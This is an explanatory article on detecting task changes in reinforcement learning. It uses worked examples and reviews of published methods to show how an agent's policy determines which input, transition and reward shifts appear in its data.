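# Detecting changes in reinforcement learning tasks when the agent's policy shapes the data

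## Three kinds of task change and how a change detector works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, which respond, and it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Many methods assume that the environment responds in the same way throughout learning. In practice its responses may change, for example when a sensor fails, a road freezes, or customers start buying something else. Change detection, a branch of statistics long used in industrial quality control, provides tests for detecting such changes in a stream of data. These tests are harder to apply in reinforcement learning because the agent's actions determine which data arrive.

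Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a kitchen, hall and living room in a row. The *state* is the room the robot is in. The *observation* is what the robot senses of that state, here a camera picture. Each minute the robot takes one *action*, which is to move left, move right or vacuum. The owner has set an app to give one point of reward only for each minute of vacuuming in the kitchen. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A trained robot heads for the kitchen and stays there. A robot with a *random policy* wanders because it picks each of the three actions with probability one third, whatever the picture shows.

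The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, (S, A, T, R, ρ₀, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the flat, a doorsill sometimes catches the wheels, so T(kitchen | hall, left) = 0.9 and T(hall | hall, left) = 0.1. R(s, a) is the reward, which is 1 for vacuuming in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent cannot read the state directly, the description also needs a function O that turns the state into an observation,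 o = O(s).

A policy, in the same notation, is a set of probabilities π(a | s). Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole run of states and actions as a product:

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The factors T come from the environment and the factors π from the agent. The record of a run depends on both, which causes most of the difficulty in detecting changes.

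### Input, transition and reward shifts

An *input shift* is a change in O while T and R stay the same. For example, if the owner paints the kitchen green, the camera picture changes, but the doorsill catches the wheels as often as before and the kitchen still earns the point. A *transition shift* is a change in T. For example, the wheels wear smooth, and a move through the doorway now succeeds five times in ten instead of nine. A *reward shift* is a change in R. For example, the owner resets the app so that vacuuming in the living room earns the point, while the camera pictures and the chance of getting through each doorway stay the same.

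An input shift can still change the robot's path even when T and R stay the same, because a policy that takes the picture as input may choose different actions in a green kitchen.

Other papers make similar divisions under different names. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the set of components that change over time the "scope", and lists piecewise change, in which the task stays fixed between change points, among the most common assumptions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split the probability of a single step into five components: the starting state, the observation, the policy as implemented, the transition and the reward. If the data change only because the agent has learned a better policy, they do not count that as a shift in the environment.

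### Watching a stream for a change

A sequential change detector receives a stream of observations X₁, X₂, X₃, … The observations follow one probability distribution, f₀, before an unknown time called the *change point*, and another, f₁, from then on. After each observation, the detector either waits or raises an alarm. An alarm before the change point is a *false alarm*. The time from the change point to a correct alarm is the *detection delay*.

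The best-known procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces to a 1954 paper by Page. CUSUM scores each observation x by its log-likelihood ratio, log f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is positive when x is more probable after the change than before it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point to the property that makes this work: on average the score is negative before the change and positive after it. CUSUM keeps a running total of the scores and never lets it fall below zero:

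Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, Wₙ would become very negative over a long period with no change, and evidence of a real change would first have to cancel that out.

Suppose the robot tries a doorway ten times, and its wheels wear out between the sixth and seventh attempts, lowering its probability of success from 0.9 to 0.5. A success scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and a failure scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61.

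| Attempt | Wheels | Result | Score | Wₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | success | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | good | success | −0.59 | 0 |
| 3 | good | failure | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 4 | good | success | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 5 | good | success | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 6 | good | success | −0.59 | 0 |
| 7 | worn | failure | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 8 | worn | success | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 9 | worn | failure | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 10 | worn | failure | +1.61 | 4.24 |

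With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at attempt 10, three attempts after the first attempt on worn wheels. A threshold of 1.5 would have caused a false alarm at attempt 3, when good wheels happened to catch. A threshold of 5 would not have triggered an alarm yet.

Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off on a change too small to spot by eye. Their data have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and after 500 samples the mean moves from 0 to 0.1. In the run they plot, the detector finds the change 60 samples late with a threshold of 2, but raises a false alarm at sample 112 with a threshold of 1.

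Making false alarms rarer lengthens the delay before a detector notices a real change. Let η be the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and D the average score per observation after the change (statisticians know D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay any detector can guarantee is about ln(η)/D, and CUSUM achieves it. For the doorway, D is the average of −0.59 and 1.61, or 0.51. The expected delay is then roughly 14 attempts if the owner accepts one false alarm per thousand attempts, and roughly 27 if the owner accepts only one per million. Halving D would also double the delay, and D is the quantity that an agent's behaviour can affect.

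### When the policy makes the data

The doorway calculation counts attempts, not minutes. A trained robot that has settled in the kitchen makes no attempts, so its wheels can wear smooth without any sign in the record. In the same flat and with the same fault, a robot with a random policy keeps trying doorways and collects evidence all day.

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) adapts CUSUM to this situation by scoring each step with log T₁(s′ | s, a)/T₀(s′ | s, a), where T₀ and T₁ are the transition probabilities before and after the change. The policy π does not appear in the score because its action probabilities are the same in the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancel. But it still affects the long-run average score per step after the change, called the *information number* I(π), because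 it influences how often each state and action occurs (its *occupancy*). The detection delay is now about ln(η)/I(π), so two policies can have very different delays for the same change and the same rate of false alarms.

The information number can also be zero. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) uses the term "dormant drift" for a change after which the original and changed systems can produce identical distributions of trajectories under the current policy. The data then contain no evidence of the change, so lowering the threshold or waiting longer does not help, and only a different policy could reveal the change.

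All of this assumes that the policy is fixed and that T₀ and T₁ are known. Neither is true for an agent that is still learning. Suppose the flat stays the same but the robot is new. In its first week it wanders, and by the third it spends most of its time in the kitchen, so pictures of the living room become rare and points become frequent. A detector that compared this week's pictures or points with last week's could well raise an alarm because the data had changed, even though the flat had not.

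One remedy is to correct for the policy before testing for a change. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, take two batches of experience from different stages of learning and estimate from each how well a third policy would do. They weight each trajectory by the probability of its actions under the third policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced it. The unknown transition probabilities cancel from the weights. If the task has not changed, the two estimates should differ only by chance. A CUSUM procedure tracks the test results over time.

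However, the correction is sensitive to the choice of third policy. In a toy task with a single state and no change, a well-chosen third policy gave false alarms in 4.6 per cent of tests and a badly chosen one in 16.9 per cent. When the two learning stages were very far apart, no third policy kept the weights stable. The method is also designed to ignore any change that doesn't affect the agent's performance.

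Without such a correction, the trade-off between speed and false alarms can be severe. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes. A "speaker" knew the colour of the goal, and a "listener" had to move there. At episode 20,000 they changed which landmark earned the reward. Their detectors used only the total reward per episode. One smoothed the rewards and compared recent ones with slightly older ones. It found the change after 104 episodes on average, but by then it had raised 298 false alarms, or one every 67 episodes, so its delay was no better than chance. A detector on the unsmoothed rewards raised no false alarms, but it missed the change in two of three runs and took 18,424 episodes to find it in the third. The detector they propose, which looks for bursts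 of variation in the smoothed rewards, averaged 11 false alarms and a delay of 251 episodes.

Learning is probably not the only cause. Smoothing over eight episodes makes neighbouring values overlap, but the test that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva applied assumes independent values. The fast detector was about as noisy in the second half of training as in the first, which fits this explanation, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

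### The claim under examination

A common view is that the policy does not matter equally for all three shifts. In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) study agents that meet a series of unlabeled tasks and have to work out which one they are in, a problem known as *context detection*. They argue that transition and reward changes "can be detected only in combination with a policy" and are therefore "more difficult to detect than changes in the input distribution". Both statements remain in the version published in 2025. In the introduction, they add that under a random policy, an agent cannot detect a change in the reward function from the observations alone.

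The narrower claim follows from the product formula above, which does not include R. A robot that acts at random therefore visits the same rooms and takes the same pictures wherever the owner puts the point. The formula does not determine how much a trained policy helps, or what happens when the record includes the rewards.

The broader comparison is less secure, because detecting an input shift also depends on the policy. If the owner paints the living room instead of the kitchen, a robot that never leaves the kitchen never photographs the new colour. The best argument for the claim is that an input shift gives stronger evidence once the robot observes it. A single picture of a green wall may settle the matter, whereas a single failure at the doorsill adds only 1.61 to the total. But this difference depends on the examples chosen, since a faint change of tint would be weaker evidence than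 a wheel falling off.

There is little direct evidence. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their mapping tests a shift in the observations. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva ran a second experiment that comes close to an input shift, in which they recoloured the landmarks. Their proposed detector took 262 episodes to respond, against 251 for the reward change, but with three runs of each, that gap is too small to count as a difference. The detector also used only rewards in both cases, and one that used the colours might have responded at once. The eight cases that follow test the claim, and each therefore records what changed, which data the detector had, and which policy produced the data.

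## A maze whose reward moves: what a random walker and a trained agent can see

The first case is a maze small enough to work out by hand. It is a binary tree. Each episode starts at the root and ends at one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, after the agent has turned left or right at ten forks in a row. Every fork and leaf has its own picture, which identifies the agent's position. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. At first the rewarded leaf is A, which the agent reaches by turning left ten times. At some unknown time the reward moves to another leaf, B. Nothing else changes, so this is a pure reward shift.

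*The configurable tree graph (CT-graph)* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of mazes of this kind, which researchers use to make series of tasks by moving the reward from leaf to leaf. These mazes are much harder for a random policy than the one in the worked case. They have waiting points before and after the forks, and a wrong action at a waiting point or a fork ends the episode. With ten forks, a policy that picks among all three actions at random has to make 21 correct choices in a row to reach the rewarded leaf. By the paper's formula, that happens about once in 10.5 billion episodes, even if the waiting points cause no delay. A policy that avoids the dead ends but still turns at random reaches the rewarded leaf once in 1,024 episodes, the same chance as the random walker in the worked case, where the tree has no dead ends.

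### What each policy sees

The random walker earns a point in 1 of every 1,024 episodes on average, always at A before the change and always at B after it. It sees each picture, makes each turn and collects points as often as before. Only the pairing of leaf and reward is different, so only an episode that ends at A or B can reveal the change. Such an episode occurs once in 512 on average, and a single one is enough to detect the change, because A always gave a point before and B never did. Half of all runs reach one within 355 episodes, but one run in twenty takes more than about 1,530.

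An agent trained to go to A turns left ten times, finds no reward and has its evidence after one episode.

| Data recorded | Random policy | Policy trained to go to A |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and turns | no difference | no difference |
| Rewards only | no difference | first episode |
| Pictures, turns and rewards | 512 episodes on average | first episode |

The top row is relevant to the claim by Dick and colleagues that a reward change is invisible in the observations under a random policy. The claim is true of any fixed policy, including the trained one. The trained agent detects the change quickly because it goes where the reward used to be and records that the reward is missing. Its observations change only later, if it responds to the missing reward by going somewhere else.

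The trained agent detects the change quickly, but it learns only that A no longer gives a reward and still has to find the new location. Dick and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has learned to reach each of the four corners of a square arena. When the goal moves to an unknown corner, the agent can only try the corners one by one. In the tree, finding the reward among the other 1,023 leaves takes 512 episodes on average if the agent never repeats a leaf. The random walker waits much longer for its first evidence of the change, but half the time that evidence is a reward at B, which also reveals the new location.

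### Evidence per step

The same reasoning works for any task with states, actions and rewards. Let q(r | s, a) be the probability of receiving reward r for action a in state s, so that rewards can be noisy. The product formula for a run then gains a factor q for each step. The policy's factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, as they did for Banerjee and colleagues, provided that the policy stays the same. If the reward and the next state are also independent of each other once the state and action are known, what remains is

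log P₁/P₀ = Σₜ [ log T₁(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)/T₀(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + log q₁(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)/q₀(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

where 0 marks the old task and 1 the new one.

The average of each term is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far a new distribution f₁ lies from an old one f₀:

KL(f₁ ‖ f₀) = Σₓ f₁(x) · ln( f₁(x)/f₀(x) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the doorway in the flat, where the chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.5, it is the 0.51 calculated earlier. The order of the distributions matters, so a repair that raised the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 would give only 0.37. The divergence is infinite if something happens under f₁ that was impossible under f₀. This is the case in the tree, where A was certain to give a reward before the change, so one visit is enough to prove that the change has happened.

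Averaging over a long run after the change gives the evidence per step:

I(π) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ d(s, a) · [ KL(T₁(·|s, a) ‖ T₀(·|s, a)) + KL(q₁(·|s, a) ‖ q₀(·|s, a)) ]

Here d(s, a) is the share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a after the task changes, called the occupancy of the pair. The amount each pair has changed is multiplied by its occupancy. A transition shift can also alter the occupancy. For instance, a new passage may lead the agent into a part of the maze it never used to enter.

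Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems*, prove the transition part of this formula for a different purpose. They consider an agent that controls a system and tries to hide when the system changed, for example when somebody came home to an apartment, from an eavesdropper who is watching it. They show that the agent can find the policy that hides the change best by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning task in which the reward for each pair is minus its KL divergence. Changing the sign of the reward gives the policy that exposes the change fastest.

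By the same algebra, recording the rewards cannot reduce the evidence, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it adds evidence whenever the agent visits a state-action pair whose reward has changed. Rewards can therefore help detection even when the transitions change too, whereas Banerjee and colleagues consider them useful only if the transitions stay the same.

If the rewards in the tree are noisy, the KL divergence is finite. Suppose the reward meter is wrong one time in ten, so the paying leaf registers a point on nine visits out of ten and every other leaf on one visit out of ten. Moving the reward from A to B then changes the reward distribution at both leaves, and the KL divergence at each is 0.8 · ln 9 = 1.76. The random walker makes the last turn into A on one move in 10,240, and likewise for B, so its evidence per move is 2 × 1.76/10,240 = 0.00034. The trained agent makes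 the last turn into A on one move in ten, so its evidence per move is 0.176, 512 times as much. The detection delay is about ln(η)/I(π), so with one false alarm per million moves, the trained agent needs about 8 episodes to detect the change and the random walker about 4,000.

The formula also shows four ways an observer can get the answer wrong. The data may not include the quantity that changed. The agent may never visit the changed pairs, or may visit them too rarely to provide useful data. The agent's own learning may also look like a change in the task.

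### When nobody records what changed

The top row of the table above is one example, since a record without rewards cannot show a reward shift under a fixed policy. Transition shifts can also be undetectable if the record leaves out the actions.

Suppose each turn in the tree goes as intended nine times in ten, and then the two actions swap effects, so that "left" leads right nine times in ten and "right" leads left just as often. The random walker chooses each action half the time, so it goes left at half the forks both before and after the swap, and the list of places it visits has the same distribution. If the list also includes its actions, the swap is obvious, because "left" now usually leads right.

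Russo and Proutiere prove more generally that a record of states alone never provides more evidence than a record of states and actions. The states-only formula first averages the transition probabilities over the policy's choice of action, which can cancel out a change. For the swapped actions, the evidence per move is as follows.

| Policy | States only | States and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left half the time | 0 | 1.76 |
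| Left 70 per cent of the time | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Always left | 1.76 | 1.76 |

If the actions are recorded, the policy doesn't affect detection, because the swap is equally large at every fork and for both actions. If they aren't recorded, detection depends on how strongly the policy favors one action. When the agent always turns left, an observer who knows the policy loses no information, because the policy already determines the action.

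A capable policy can also hide a change from a record of states. Russo and Proutiere study a system with two state variables and one control signal, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on each variable. At the change point, a constant disturbance starts to push one variable by 0.5 and the other by 0.7 at each step. If the controller carries on as before, the states yield evidence of 0.37 per step. The controller that hides the disturbance best pushes back against it. Its signal acts almost entirely on the second variable, so it can cancel nearly all of the 0.7 but hardly any of the 0.5, and the evidence falls to 0.12. An observer of the states would need about three times as long to notice the change. Their controller is designed to hide the change and has access to the time it occurs, but a controller designed only to keep the system steady may do much the same, like a driver who holds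 the wheel against a crosswind, so that the wind is much easier to detect from the angle of the wheel than from the car's track.

### When the agent does not go there, or hardly ever

Suppose now that A keeps its reward and a third leaf, C, starts to give a reward of five points. The trained agent always turns left, so its occupancy at C is zero and it gets no evidence of the change. This is an example of the dormant drift described in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*. The random walker reaches C once in 1,024 episodes. It was 512 times slower than the trained agent to detect the reward moving away from A, but it is the only one of the two that can detect the new reward at C.

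Most learning agents act at random some of the time, so they still reach, though rarely, places they would otherwise never reach. Suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance of turning right at each fork. How often it reaches C then depends on how many right turns it takes to get there.

| Right turns on the way to C | Number of such leaves | Average episodes per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 |
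| 2 | 45 | 603 |
| 3 | 120 | about 11,500 |
| 10 | 1 | about 10 trillion |

The trained agent with occasional random turns is a better detector than the random walker for the 55 leaves in the top two rows, but a worse one for the other 968. For most of those, it detects the reward so rarely that the result is practically the same as never detecting it. Occasional random turns mostly lead the agent to explore places near its usual path.

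*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) addresses the same difficulty, that most of the informative state-action pairs may be rare under a learned policy, and even under the best possible one. The method therefore schedules episodes of random probing. It also tests rewards and transitions separately, much as the formula above has a term for each.

Low occupancy and a missing record need different remedies. If the agent visits C once in 603 episodes, waiting longer or adding a few visits is enough to detect a change there. If nobody records the rewards, more visits to C won't help an observer who sees only the record.

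### When learning looks like a change

An agent that is still learning in the tree can set off a false alarm, like the new robot in the flat. As the agent learns to go to A, its share of rewarded episodes rises from 1 in 1,024 to nearly all, even though the reward hasn't moved.

The likelihood ratio above avoids this mistake because it conditions on the state and the action. A gave a reward before the agent learned to go there and still does, so each visit scores zero, however often the agent comes. But the detector must know, or have estimated, what each action in each state used to produce, and an agent that has just discovered A has little past data about it.

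If the observer also counts the agent's choice of actions as evidence, the formula gains another term. Russo and Proutiere show that this term is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, averaged over the states the agent visits. For a walker that used to turn at random and now always turns left, it is ln 2 = 0.69 per move, or 6.9 per episode. The real move of the reward in the noisy tree gave the trained agent only 1.76 per episode. An observer who assumed that the policy was fixed would therefore mistake the walker's learning for evidence of a change in the task, and would gather this false evidence about four times as fast as the trained agent gathers real evidence. If an agent switches from one fixed route to another, the term is infinite. The first new turn proves that something has changed, but that may be only the agent's policy.

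*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) states that when transitions and policy are both deterministic, new states or different actions are a good sign that the transitions have changed, provided that the policy has not. In the tree, if an agent turns left ten times and arrives somewhere other than A, the transitions have changed. But an agent that is still learning may end up somewhere else because it chose to turn right.

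The distinction is harder to draw when several agents share a maze. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva point out that when one agent changes its policy, the observations and rewards of the others can change too. Suppose a second agent opens and closes gates in the tree and learns a new routine. The transitions really do change for the first agent, even though nobody has altered the maze. Whether an alarm would be false depends on whether the second agent counts as part of the task, which cannot be determined from the data.

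### Losses and gains

The trained agent detected at once that A had stopped giving reward, but it would never detect that C had started giving more. This asymmetry appears in any task where an agent settles on what has worked best so far. The agent observes a fall in the value of its habitual choice because it keeps making that choice, but it doesn't observe a rise in the value of an option it has given up.

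The asymmetry can be stated exactly for bandits, tasks where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The tree is a bandit with 1,024 options if each complete route counts as one option. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) study options whose rewards can only fall, such as news stories that go stale. For each option, their algorithm averages the latest rewards, adds a margin for chance, and treats the result as a ceiling on the reward the option can give now. It always picks the option with the highest ceiling. If rewards never rise, old ceilings remain valid, so the agent needs to watch only the options it is using and has no reason to recheck one it abandoned for good cause. If rewards can rise, an old ceiling may no longer hold, so algorithms for that case add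 random exploration, a change detector or a rule for forgetting old data.

Seznec and colleagues use a theorem from a textbook on bandits to show how much can go wrong. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. Suppose a policy has regret R over T rounds in a task with two options and no change. Then, for long enough runs, there is a version of the task with two change points in which its regret is at least T/(22R). With a million rounds and R = 50, that is about 900. The proof takes the option that the policy rarely tries and raises its reward above the other's for a while. The less often the policy tries that option, the longer the rise can last before the agent is likely to notice, so an agent with very low regret while nothing changes can lose more when the other option improves.

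Seznec and colleagues also show that worst-case regret grows at the same rate whether or not rewards can rise, so losses can still do harm. If rewards never rise, the agent benefits only in easy tasks, where one option is clearly ahead and the agent's regret between changes grows only with the logarithm of T.

Seznec and colleagues tested the idea on clicks on Yahoo front-page news stories in May 2009, between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when click rates tend to fall. Their algorithm, which never explores on purpose, did better than one that explores at random once they had tuned its margins, especially on a day when one story was far ahead of the rest. A method with a built-in change detector did about as well as theirs when they turned off the detector method's forced exploration. They add that both would do very badly in the worst case if rewards could rise.

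Transition shifts show the same pattern. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton compared three learning agents in small grid mazes. Two of them used Dyna-Q, a method that learns a model of the maze and plans with it. In one experiment, a wall closed the short path to the goal after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened. Both Dyna-Q agents reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. In the other experiment, the agents learned a long path for 3,000 steps, and then a shortcut opened while the long path stayed open. Only one agent found the shortcut, a version of Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The version without the bonus kept to the long path. Its model contained no shortcut, so planning gave it no reason to look for one. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward during the first 3,000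 steps.

Sutton's agents had no alarm, so these figures measure recovery rather than detection. The third agent, which used another learning method, illustrates the difference. Its usual path to the goal stopped working, but it earned almost no more reward in the remaining 2,000 steps. The asymmetry concerns which changes appear in the data, and an agent may still fail to adapt to a loss it has experienced.

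### Changes that are everywhere

So far, each change except the swapped actions has affected only one or two places. A noisier camera would be an input shift that affects every fork and leaf. If the standard deviation of its brightness reading rises from 1 to 1.5, the formula then needs a term for the pictures, whose KL divergence is 0.22 in every state. Since the occupancies add up to 1, the evidence is 0.22 per picture under the random policy, the trained policy and any other. With one false alarm per million pictures, any agent would detect the fault in about 63 pictures, or six episodes.

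If the noise affects only the picture at C, the trained agent never sees it and the random walker sees it once in 1,024 episodes, just as with the extra reward at C. How often an agent sees an input shift is therefore independent of its policy only if the shift is about equally strong everywhere the agent might go.

Other kinds of change can also appear throughout the maze. The swapped actions gave 1.76 per move under every policy, as long as the actions were recorded. That is eight times the evidence from the noisy camera, so the transition shift is much easier to detect here. The sizes are arbitrary, and a noisier camera or a milder steering fault would reverse the order. But the comparison counts against a general rule that input shifts are easier to detect, and it suggests that much of their reputation for being easy comes from examples in which the whole picture changes at once.

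An input shift can even be undetectable from the pictures a random walker sees. Suppose A and the leaf next to it, which share the same last fork, swap pictures. The random walker reaches both leaves equally often from that fork, so every sequence of pictures is exactly as probable as before. An observer who also records the turns gets an informative episode once in 512 on average, the same as when the reward moved from A to B. The agent that always turns left sees the wrong picture in its first episode after the swap.

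## Labelling tasks while still learning: experiments on a tree graph, a grid and a simulated cheetah

The observer in the hand-worked tree example knew which leaf used to give the reward. An agent that is still learning has to find this out from its own data. It may also need to recognise a task it has met before, because it may already have a good policy for it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes task boundaries, which mark when the task changes and so a good time to store what the agent has learned, from task identities, which name the task so that the agent can choose a suitable policy. Many methods assume that they will be given these labels, but *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are often unavailable. Context detection tries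 to recover them from the data.

Some methods recognize a task by its appearance. Pan and colleagues describe one that trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, for each task. It then picks the task whose autoencoder best reconstructs the current input. The method can't separate tasks that look the same, such as the tree with its reward at A and the tree with its reward at B. That also requires data on actions or rewards.

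### Prediction errors as evidence

In 2006, Bruno da Silva and colleagues published Reinforcement Learning Context Detection, a method that keeps several models of the environment and tracks how well each one predicts what happens next. If none predicts well, the method starts a new model. It works only for tasks with discrete states and actions.

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous states. Their method, MBCD, trains a group of neural networks for each task to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. After every step, it updates a CUSUM total for each known task k:

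Wₖ ← max(0, Wₖ + log pₖ(s′, r | s, a)/p_current(s′, r | s, a))

The total for task k rises when that task's model predicts the step better than the current task's model. MBCD also keeps a total for a new task. Because it has no data for such a task, this total rises when the current model's error is larger than a set number of its own predicted standard deviations. When a total passes the threshold, the agent switches to the policy for that task or, if the task is new, starts a new policy.

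Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that earns reward for moving forward at a target speed. They disabled or reversed a joint, added a headwind, or changed the target speed. They used a threshold of 100, for which CUSUM theory gives a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step, yet the totals still crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change. At 0.51 per attempt, the doorway in the flat would have taken about 200 attempts to reach the same threshold. Detection was probably faster on Half-Cheetah because simulated physics has very little noise, so a good model predicts the next state closely and a faulty joint causes errors far larger than the model predicts.

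The theory assumes that the models are known, but MBCD has to learn them, so each new task starts with a warm-up period that ends when the networks in the group mostly agree. MBCD also failed to distinguish the headwind from normal running. It used the same model for both, because the wind hardly changed the transitions, and a single policy did well in both.

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, used prediction errors to guide the agent's behaviour. Their agent trains one model to predict the next observation and another to predict the reward, and gets extra reward wherever these models are wrong. It therefore probes the environment by going back to the parts that have changed. They tested it in an endless grid where green items gave a point and red items took one away. When they swapped the colours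 of the items and background, an agent without the extra reward failed completely, then recovered at once when the old colours returned. With a weight of 0.85 on the extra reward for observation errors, the agent adapted to the new colours.

The reward model's errors rose when the rewards switched, and the observation model's errors rose when the pictures changed. The observation errors were slightly noisier, as Steinparz and colleagues expected, because a picture is harder to predict than a single number. This is weak evidence against the view that input shifts are easier to detect, because both kinds of item were common and easy to reach, so the agent kept meeting the changed rewards. There was also no alarm threshold, so there are no delays or false alarm rates to compare.

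### How SWOKS compares batches of experience

Dick and colleagues don't model the environment. Their method, SWOKS (Sliced Wasserstein Online Kolmogorov–Smirnov), compares recent data with older data from the same stream.

SWOKS first combines the data from each step into one list of numbers, made up of φ (the policy network's internal representation of the observation), the action and the reward. It multiplies the reward by the square root of the number of entries in φ, so if φ has 200 entries, the factor is 14.1. Without this scaling, the single reward would have little effect on a distance calculated from 200 other numbers.

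SWOKS then groups the steps into batches of 240 and measures how far the latest batch lies from the batch 30,000 steps earlier. The *Wasserstein distance* pairs each point in one batch with a point in the other so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible:

W(A, B) = min over pairings σ of √( Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − B_σ(i)‖² )

Finding the best pairing is slow for large batches. It is easy when the points lie on a line, because sorting both batches and pairing the points in order gives the best result. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* therefore projects the points onto lines in many directions, calculates the distance on each line and combines the results.

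Suppose an agent visits two leaves equally often. The picture is 0 at the first leaf and 1 at the second, and the reward moves from the first leaf to the second. The points (picture, reward) are (0, 1) and (1, 0) before the reward moves, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) after.

| Direction of the line | Before | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Reward only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
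| Halfway between them | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1.41 | 1 |

The change appears only along directions that combine the pictures with the rewards. The average over all directions is 0.53. SWOKS can detect some reward shifts under a random policy because its data include the rewards.

While the agent is learning, any two batches 30,000 steps apart will differ to some extent, so SWOKS tests whether the distances have grown. It compares the latest 125 distances with the previous 125 using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which finds the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of older distances below x and the share of recent ones below x. SWOKS raises an alarm if a gap that large would occur with a probability of less than 0.001 when nothing had changed. For two sets of 125 distances, the gap must be more than 0.247.

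An agent that keeps repeating this test will eventually get false alarms. The listed settings for the tree experiment below suggest that each iteration of learning gathers 128 steps from each of four parallel copies of the tree. Each task would then last about 384,000 steps, or 1,600 batches, and testing after every batch at a level of 0.001 would give one or two false alarms per task on average. The standard remedy is to divide the level by the number of tests, but that number isn't known in advance because the stream has no fixed end. Dick and colleagues instead multiply the older distances by a factor β = 1.1, so that small increases don't count. They chose this correction after preliminary tests and leave its exact effect on error rates to future work.

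SWOKS doesn't test for a task change during the first 50,000 steps of a new task, or the first 100,000 in the grid experiment, because the agent's policy changes quickly while it learns and would trigger a false detection. After that, SWOKS relies on learning methods that change the policy in small steps.

SWOKS raises an alarm some time after the task changes, and by then the agent has been training the old task's policy on data from the new task. SWOKS therefore saves a copy of the policy every 50 iterations and keeps the last two copies. After an alarm, it discards the current policy and stores an earlier copy for the old task. Each policy is a *mask*, a set of numbers that determines how strongly the agent uses each connection in a fixed network.

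These settings imply a rough minimum delay. After a change, at least 31 of the 125 recent distances have to be clearly larger than the old ones to open a gap of 0.247. At 240 steps each, that takes about 7,400 steps. A trained agent in the tree below needs five actions to reach a leaf, so this is almost 1,500 episodes, although the reward disappears in the first one. Once the new task has lasted 30,000 steps, the distances fall again because both batches come from it, so a change that causes no alarm within roughly 40,000 steps will probably never cause one.

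### Recognizing an old task by running its policy

After an alarm, SWOKS checks whether the agent has met the new task before. It runs each stored policy in turn and compares the fresh data with the data stored for that policy's task. It accepts the first task for which the test finds no significant difference, and creates a new label if every stored task differs significantly. SWOKS has to rerun the stored policies because the data depend on the policy as well as the task. For example, when the reward is at leaf B, an agent that goes to leaf A produces different data from an agent that goes to B.

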